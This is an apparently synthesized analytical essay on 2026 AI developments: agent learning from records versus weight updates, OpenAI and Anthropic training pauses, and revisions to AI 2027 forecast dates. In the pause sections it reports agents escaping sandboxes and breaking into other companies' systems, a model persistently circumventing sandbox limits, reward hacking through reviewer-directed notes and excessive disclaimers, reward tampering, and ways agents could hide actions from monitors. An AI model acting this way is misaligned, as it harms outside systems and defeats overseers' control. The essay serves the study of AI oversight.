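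One direct comparison favours text. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks in four settings: fixing a software library, managing files, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and repairing database queries. The model worked through each setting's tasks in sequence. The researchers scored its first attempts at each task before letting it learn from them, so any improvement in the score had to come from what it learned on earlier tasks.

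| What the model carried forward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| New weights, from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Records of earlier attempts, in context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The records alone helped more than twice as much as the new weights alone. Adding weight updates to the best version of the records raised the average by 2.2 percentage points, not much more than the measurement uncertainty. A self-distillation method used alone averaged 27.1%, which was worse than no learning.

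Weight updates seemed to teach the model something that records of old attempts didn't. When given the records, the model stopped looking up things it had already found, which saved time. But it also skipped checks it still needed and increasingly submitted database repairs without running a single query first. Reinforcement learning restored much of this checking while keeping the time savings.

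The result may not hold for much longer periods of work. On the longest sequence, the 44 database tasks, weight updates alone slightly beat the best records, 33.1% to 32.7%. After a year of work, an agent might have too much experience to store as text, which would make training more attractive. But a larger model might make better use of its records than this one did.

Saved notes also help a company that replaces its models every couple of months, because the next model can read them. When Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large, a French company's model, notes from the work of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points. Notes from Mistral Large raised Sonnet 5's rate by about 7 points. Developers generally can't transfer weight changes between models of different designs, so a developer that stored a year of experience in an agent's weights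 would need another way to pass it on when a better base model arrived.

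## When did developers interrupt training in 2026, and why?

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its most advanced models twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days from 20 September. Anthropic switched off some of its training tasks for several weeks that summer, and in November it postponed the pre-training of its next model. The summer and September stops followed incidents in which agents accessed computer systems or the internet without permission. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain doesn't face a serious decision about slowing down until October 2027.

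| When (2026) | Company | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Nothing, but it threw away recent training | Three days' work lost | The same run, from an earlier checkpoint |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks | About a month | Apparently, training itself |
| Spring or early summer | OpenAI | Internal use of a long-running model | Not stated | Training of that model |
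| July–August | OpenAI | RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Some research work, under new controls |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | The largest planned RL run | Not stated | Smaller training runs and tests |
| July–August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks and some security tests | Several weeks | Lower-risk RL |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests by AI agents |
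| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Training of frontier models, from 1 October |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Research and product releases |

### Three days of training thrown away

Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these behaviors, changed the tasks that had led to them, and resumed training.

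Daily updates would make this kind of repair harder. If Anthropic had been giving its researchers new weights every morning, up to three versions with the bad habits could have written research code before anyone noticed. Restoring the checkpoint wouldn't have removed that code or any training data those versions produced.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning (RL) environments for about a month. An environment consists of a training task, the tools the model can use, and the program that scores its work. Anthropic was adding environments faster than it could vet them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their private reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after repairs.

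OpenBrain would probably have the same problem, because it trains Agent-2 on a growing collection of tasks. Automatic checks help, but Anthropic found that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training.

To see how much harm such tasks can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox (the closed-off computer environment where an agent works), attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. It had behaved much less badly before this training. All 80 environments were faulty, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a small share of bad tasks would do. But it helps explain why a company would hold up training to check its tasks.

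### OpenAI stopped using a model but kept training it

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily stopped its staff from using a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying to get around them and sometimes succeeded.

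OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions, and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July staff had been using the model again for several weeks, but OpenAI didn't say how long the pause had lasted.

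In this case, the model's work stopped, and further training was part of the repair. OpenAI temporarily stopped using its newest weights for internal research, which is one of Agent-2's five features. It did not give up any of the others it may have had.

### The summer pauses

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored code execution fairly quickly, with more restrictions, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time.

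OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company wanted time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. After the two weeks, the largest planned RL run remained on hold while OpenAI carried out smaller runs, partly to gather evidence about how its models behaved.

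OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It is unclear whether the large run had begun before the pause, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" a run it had "previously paused". If the run hadn't begun, OpenAI was delaying a new version, but if it had and OpenAI resumed from the last checkpoint, the pause was much more like a break in Agent-2's training.

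OpenAI had another reason to slow work on GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said that the model might have critical hacking abilities, and that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI still released Astra ten weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary gap, so release dates alone don't show the pause.

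The monitoring that OpenAI added in August could make later interruptions smaller. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, whom OpenAI expects to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a company can stop one run within an hour, it has less reason to stop all of them for two weeks. But the monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

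Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, Anthropic stopped training its unreleased models in higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most reinforcement learning was running again, but some environments were waiting for a manual review and others for a better monitor.

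If a model loses reward whenever a monitor in its training environment catches an escape attempt, training favours attempts that the monitor misses. Anthropic adapted its monitor to avoid this, but didn't explain how.

The pause doesn't seem to have delayed Anthropic for long, since the company had finished training two more internal models by the end of October.

### The September stop and the shelved release

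On 20 September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration mistake to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a misprint for the 20th.

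OpenAI used part of the pause to have teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults and barred internet access during frontier model training. It also reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

The August repairs were not enough. On 1 September, OpenAI reported a reassuring result from a test based on the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Less than three weeks later, a research model got onto the internet through a setup mistake. A test based on one failure can show that a developer has dealt with that failure, but it may be little help in predicting the next one.

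On 22 October, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

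On 28 September, in the middle of the 11-day pause, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Three days later OpenAI was training frontier models again. It evidently didn't think it should stop frontier training just because a model was unfit for release, and OpenBrain takes the same view when it keeps Agent-2 from the public.

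### Anthropic delays its next base model

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's last interruption of the year, which didn't follow an incident. The company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

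Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

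Outsiders have little way of judging how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had simply finished pre-training one group of models and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The post still takes the delay to be real, because Anthropic had disclosed it to investors on 26 October in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. Customers also continued to get new models, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 coming out on 9 November.

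Even a genuine six-week delay might have little effect on progress. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can presumably use the six weeks to improve its training methods for the January run.

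The planned run is harder to reconcile with *AI 2027* than the delay is. Dean expected no large pre-training runs in 2027, but Anthropic intends to start pre-training a new frontier model that January, the month when Agent-2's daily updates begin in the scenario. If the run is large and goes ahead, Dean's forecast will be wrong for at least one leading company.

### The October 2027 decision in *AI 2027*

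By October 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team has found signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, and someone has leaked a memo about them to the press. The US government sets up an oversight committee with the company. Worried researchers ask the committee to freeze all internal use of Agent-4, but the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only about two months behind.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings to AI 2027. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. OpenBrain gives it quick extra training that makes the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 then designs Agent-5. In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, and investigators then catch Agent-4 lying. OpenBrain shuts it down, goes back to an older model and develops new ones that reason in readable English.

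OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training more than a year earlier than this, with much weaker models, although their race was also close. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to techtrenches.dev, he had said in October that Anthropic probably lost a large part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. OpenBrain would lose about a fifth of its two-month lead by stopping for 11 days. The scenario therefore seems to have underestimated how willing companies in a close race would be to stop briefly.

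The committee's decision is harder, though. After July the evidence was conclusive, because OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI also had specific faults to fix and could expect to resume within weeks. The researchers in the scenario have only indirect evidence, and they can't promise an end date. The real companies have shown little willingness to stop on those terms. Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Axios notes that in February Anthropic weakened its earlier commitment to pause the training of models that it couldn't control.

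In 2026, OpenAI gave its long-running model more training and put it back to work, roughly as OpenBrain does in the race ending, but OpenAI also added monitoring and tested the model on past failures. Anthropic's February rollback is closer to the slowdown ending. Anthropic returned to older weights instead of trying to train the bad behavior out of the newer ones, so it didn't have to worry that the model had only learned to hide that behavior.

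### Do the pauses refute uninterrupted training?

At first sight, the interruptions are fairly strong evidence against the idea that a company could train without a break in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped the kind of training that Agent-2 needs most, in which a model runs code and uses tools. OpenAI had to stop it twice between July and October, and its September tests found faults that it hadn't known about. More capable agents will presumably be better at finding such faults, so a company that wanted to train continuously in 2027 might have to stop more often.

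But *AI 2027* doesn't rule out interruptions to Agent-2's training. The training would still be open-ended if an accident halted it for two weeks and OpenBrain then continued from the same weights.

The pauses could instead be short breaks in near-constant reinforcement learning. OpenAI's two stops add up to 25 days. If a developer had updated an agent every day from 1 January to 4 December except during the same stops, it would have missed about 25 of 338 updates, or 7%. Smaller runs also continued while OpenAI held back its largest one.

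This is a good description of how busy the companies' training clusters were, but it isn't evidence that they trained any one agent continuously. OpenAI wrote about separate runs, some planned, some paused and some restarted. Neither company described an agent it meant to keep training indefinitely.

Anthropic's new waiting period could affect an agent like Agent-2 more than any of these pauses. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

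With daily updates, the effect would depend on what counts as a new model. If each night's weights counted, the version doing the research would always be about 14 updates behind the newest one. Training could continue every night, but each improvement would take two weeks longer to help produce the next. If one night's improvement were too small to count, a developer could update its agent every day for a year without ever having to wait, even if the agent became far more capable over that year. Amodei has also proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates for that proposal assume that it would cover every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption.

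## How did the scenario authors change their dates?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026. By 10 November 2026 they and four colleagues expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, which is when it happens in *AI 2027*.

News reports often describe all of these forecasts as dates for "AGI", but they concern four milestones:

- Superhuman coder (SC), an AI that outdoes the best human programmers.
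- Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Lifland describes SC as similar to this but somewhat harder to reach.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

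| Milestone | Published | Author | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | April 2025 | Lifland | 2030 |
| SC | June 2025 | Kokotajlo | Around early 2028 |
| AC | December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 |
| AC | December 2025 | Lifland | Early 2032 |
| AC | April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| AC | April 2026 | Lifland | Mid-2030 |
| AC | August 2026 | Brendan Halstead, a colleague | Before 2030 (he gave 60% by January 2030) |
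| SAR | August 2026 | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 |
| SAR | November 2026 | All six authors | During 2027 |
| TED-AI | November 2026 | All six authors | Close to the end of 2027 (35–65% before 2028) |

Since August 2026 the writers have assumed in their forecasts that companies go as fast as the technology allows. Before then they hadn't agreed on whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns, so small differences between the earlier and later rows don't mean much.

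### Later than 2027 from the start

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its forecasting model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he had added time for possible mistakes in the model. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, he said he was glad he had added it and that 2030 looked closer to the truth.

One person who went looking for such mistakes was titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name and who published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025. The main target was a growth curve. The model extended the time horizon measured by METR, which is the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the doubling before it. If the first doubling takes *d* months,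 then infinitely many doublings take

*d* + 0.9*d* + 0.81*d* + … = 10*d* months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 10*d* months, however short it was to begin with.

Some invented numbers show why this is a problem. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 10,000 minutes, or about a month of full-time work.

| Horizon today | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling is 10% faster than the last |
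|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| A millionth of that | 132 months | 43 months |

With the accelerating curve, assuming today's AI is a million times worse delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by only 15 months. The date depends mostly on the assumed 10% and very little on the measurements. titotal thought the case for this assumption was weak, and found that a graph the project had shared did not match the project's own model.

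Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted that titotal had found several mistakes and unclear passages, and offered $500 in thanks. But he didn't think the critique refuted the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, or that it should change their median forecasts much.

The project later moved partway towards titotal's view of the curve. Its August 2026 update calls the reliance on time horizons a huge weakness, because people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate, and this can lead to vastly different dates. The error in the graph also mattered, because anyone who judged the forecast by the graph would have thought that time horizons were growing a third more slowly than predicted. In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project found that they were growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph, but at 1.04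 times the pace of a typical run of the original model.

### The December 2025 model

In December 2025 the project published a new model, and Kokotajlo's median for AC became late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032. Their earlier dates were for SC, which is harder to reach than AC, so comparing the dates directly understates how much the forecasts changed. Even on that comparison, Lifland's median moved about two years later.

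The project said it changed its dates mainly because it now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before coding becomes fully automatic. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. A randomised trial by METR had found that open-source developers took longer to finish their tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools.

### Coding agents brought the dates forward

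By April 2026 both medians for AC had moved at least a year and a quarter earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons:

1. The project switched to a new version of METR's time horizons. METR (2026) had added tasks and moved to new testing software in January.
2. It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
3. It concluded that horizons were doubling faster. Its median estimate of the doubling time had been 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo now put it at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5.
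4. Kokotajlo lowered the horizon that he thought an AC would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The third change probably had the largest effect. If each doubling takes 4 months instead of 5.5, ten doublings take 40 months instead of 55. The fourth change removes only about 1.6 doublings, because 3 is roughly 2^1.6, so it shortens Kokotajlo's forecast by about six months. It is also the most subjective change, because nobody has measured what horizon a company would need before it could do without its engineers.

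The project also cited as supporting evidence that Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and that some company researchers it respects were still predicting automated research sooner than the project itself did. It gave the researchers' predictions little weight. The medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier along with those for AC.

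By August the dates had moved earlier again, but only slightly. The project now relied mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo thought that the uplift was about 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that AC would need an uplift of about 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, after a correction, a doubling time of 3.5 months, for which the same calculation gives late 2027.

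Kokotajlo was struck that this method, a revenue-based method and the old time-horizon method all gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself. The project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

### How fast is reality compared with the scenario?

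Kokotajlo also had a forecasting method that needed no model of AI research. The forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If so, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and shifts the remaining dates to match.

*AI 2027* has a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so progress on this measure was roughly a third as fast as predicted. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was slower still. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the way. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted.

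In February 2026 the project combined such comparisons into an overall pace of about 65%. Other ways of averaging gave figures from 58% to 84%. The highest figures came from weighting all 15 predictions equally, which the project thought was misleading because seven of them were about computing power.

To turn a pace into a date, divide the time an event takes in the scenario by the pace. The scenario's coding becomes fully automatic around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace this takes

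21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months,

which leads to December 2027. The project raised its figure to about 75% in July and to a range of 70–90% in August.

| Assessment | Pace | Full coding automation at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% | December 2027 |
| July 2026 | About 75% | August 2027 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | March to October 2027 |

The same division lengthens every later stage. At 65%, the scenario's one-year move from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year and a half and ends in mid-2029. The project thought even this was too fast, because it expected companies' computing power and workforces to grow more slowly. With that slowdown included, the period ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

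Part of the rise between February and August may come from a change in which predictions the project counted. In August it dropped its oldest predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Since SWE-bench had lagged badly, leaving it out would raise the average. The project also dropped predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace, and this could have lowered the average. So the two figures don't show how much of the change was real acceleration.

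### What METR measured at Anthropic

The largest change of dates followed METR's report of 5 November 2026 on how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR fitted one trend to the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to the scores since then, including those of unreleased models. The second trend rose 1.9 times as fast as the first.

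METR's report contains several figures that are easy to confuse. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists most of them.

| Figure | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with before | A statistical estimate |
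| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same comparison under other choices of analysis | Repeating the estimate |
| 1.4 times | The comparison when the index includes models from all developers | A second version of the estimate |
| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026 | A judgement from all the evidence |
| Perhaps 80% | The share of the current acceleration that is due to AI | A guess |

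The figure of 1.4 fits poorly with the main conclusion, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration never happened. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case a comparison across companies understates real progress.

The estimate could also be too high because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, or because progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, as Infobae reports. It could be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further. Anthropic's best models already get nearly everything right on the company's own benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

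The 80% is the weakest number and the one that matters most for the scenario, in which AI itself drives the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but better ideas from people, better data and a larger staff remain possible causes. METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they don't isolate AI's effect. METR also heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

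The material that Anthropic removed from the report also included key intermediate measurements and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Seeing it might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Members of METR's team also disagreed with each other on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

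### From METR's estimate to 1.7 times

Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) worked out what METR's numbers would mean for *AI 2027*. It concluded that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, which was five months ahead of the scenario.

Two simple calculations give the 1.7. The first takes 80% of the measured increase:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

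The second starts from METR's rounder judgement of 2 and treats the causes as multiplying each other, so that AI accounts for 80% of a doubling:

2^0.8 = 1.74.

Uncertainty about the real acceleration makes the AI-driven part uncertain too. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the AI-driven part by the first method would be 1.24 for a real acceleration of 1.3 and 2.6 for a real acceleration of 3.

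The comparison with the scenario is less obvious than it looks. *AI 2027* has AI speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026, so a factor of 1.7 in the autumn sounds roughly on schedule. But the 1.7 applies to all progress, including the part that comes from having more chips, which AI assistance does little to speed up. Suppose that better algorithms normally account for half of progress and more computing power for the other half. Algorithmic progress would then have to speed up 2.4 times to produce 1.7 overall:

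0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7.

The scenario passes 2.4 around the turn of the year and reaches 3 in January 2027. If algorithms account for less than half of progress, they would have to speed up even more, and Anthropic would be further ahead of the scenario. The five-month figure therefore depends on METR's guess of 80% and on how one divides progress between algorithms and computing power.

The conclusion reverses at the low end of METR's range. With the same even split, the scenario's 50% speed-up of algorithmic progress in early 2026 is an overall factor of 1.25. An AI-driven factor of 1.24 in October 2026 would put Anthropic more than half a year behind the scenario.

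### Why all six now expected 2027

Lifland and colleagues called METR's report the biggest reason for their new dates. Less than three months earlier, the project's model had put the probability of an AI-driven factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026 at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive of the three sets.

A result that a forecaster thought this unlikely may mean that the world is moving faster than they believed, or it may be wrong. Some doubt about the result would have been reasonable, since METR itself would not have been surprised by a much lower number. Zvi thought the surprise reflected on the forecasters more than on the result, since the companies had been reporting something similar. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. Zvi noted that Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15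 to 1.3 times for the year.

Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of getting from the new evidence to a date for SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AIs' research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
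| Extend the growth in research uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can drive runaway progress | During 2027 |
| Run the project's own model and keep only the runs that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they are far from independent. Several use Anthropic's data or its employees' self-reports, and two of them start from METR's estimate or a closely related one. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

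The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's number, which would mean discarding more than 96% of them under Kokotajlo's settings. In a typical remaining simulation, AIs already had the research taste of an average human researcher in September 2026. The date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the AI-driven factor to have been only 1.2 in May.

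The method that gives mid-2028 isn't clearly the cautious one either. It leaves out any further speed-up from automation, so its date is too late if AI keeps accelerating research. It also relies on the employees' claims being accurate, so its date is too early if they exaggerate.

All six forecasters settled on 2027 for SAR, assuming nobody deliberately slows down by much. This was a very large change for Lifland, whose April median for AC, an easier milestone, was mid-2030. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They were also openly arguing for a pause, which gave them more reason to publicise an early date but doesn't make the date wrong.

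### Evidence about continuous training played no part

The project said it changed its dates because of time horizons, coding agents, revenue, surveys and METR's estimate. None of these is evidence about continuous training, because none depends on how often a developer updates an agent's weights. The scenario's claim that companies would frequently update their models couldn't affect the 65% pace either, because the project graded that claim in words and calculated the pace only from predictions with numbers.

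The closest thing to an exception came in August, when the project changed its model to account for the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it benefits from a better algorithm. This made very fast progress after AC less likely. The project made the change to correct its model, not in response to news about how any company trains.

The evidence that brought SAR forward to 2027 came from Anthropic, which seems to have been making separate versions. If METR is right about the acceleration, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace, yet nothing in the public record suggests that it was updating an agent every day.

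## How did the scenario authors change their account of how progress speeds up?

The AI Futures Project still expects AI to speed up AI research, as it did in *AI 2027*. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it changed its estimates of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated, and how it measures that help. In August 2026 it also began to account for training time, because most discoveries about training don't improve a company's agents until the company has used them to train a model. Updating models daily could shorten that delay.

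| Version | What the dates start from | Includes training time? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, takeoff forecast | A superhuman coder in March 2027 | No | No increase in training compute |
| December 2025 | METR's time horizons | No | Unclear about deliberate slowdowns |
| August 2026 | Coding uplift, revenue and time horizons | Yes | Progress is as fast as is technically feasible |
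| November 2026 | Mainly METR's estimate for Anthropic | Yes, in the project's own model | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

"Takeoff" is the forecasters' word for the period after automated coding, when progress is supposed to become very fast.

### The feedback loop in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to more computing power and about half to better algorithms, which produce more capable models from the same computing power. AI agents speed up the search for algorithms by writing experiment code and eventually helping to choose the experiments. A company uses the improved algorithms to train a better agent, which speeds up the research further.

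The scenario's "AI R&D progress multiplier" is the speed of algorithmic progress with AI divided by its speed without AI. It rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 2 with the latest Agent-1 and 3 with Agent-2. Agent-2's research taste, or judgement about what to study, only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile, so much of the later speed-up has to come from improving it.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, used the multiplier to estimate when AI would reach each milestone after the superhuman coder. It started with how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI, through better software alone. It then shortened that time using the multiplier, which grew along the way.

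Suppose, as an invented example, that people would need six years. If AI makes the first three years of work go 4 times as fast and the other three 10 times as fast, the whole step takes

3 ÷ 4 + 3 ÷ 10 = 1.05 years.

At a constant 4 times it would take a year and a half, so the loop saves a further five months or so.

Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for limits on how far algorithms can improve. In their example, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year until AI makes research 100 times as fast, after which the cost halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have reached the limits of what is possible after another 5 to 10 years, the AIs reach them after about 18 to 37 days. Faster research therefore brings a burst of progress whose size depends on how much is left to discover.

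### December 2025: less help before full automation

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) places the December model in a line of forecasts going back to Hans Moravec. In 1988 he compared how many operations per second computers and the human brain perform, and predicted human-level AI for 2010. He later changed this to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, and converted expected algorithmic progress into extra training compute. Forecasters call the total "effective compute". If a new algorithm reaches the same ability with half the compute, effective compute doubles even if the company buys no chips. Later models by Tom Davidson and the research organisation Epoch added the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up progress by doing some of the research.

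In its December model, the AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder (AC) would need. It also assumed a smaller speed-up before an AC arrived, which was the main reason for its later dates.

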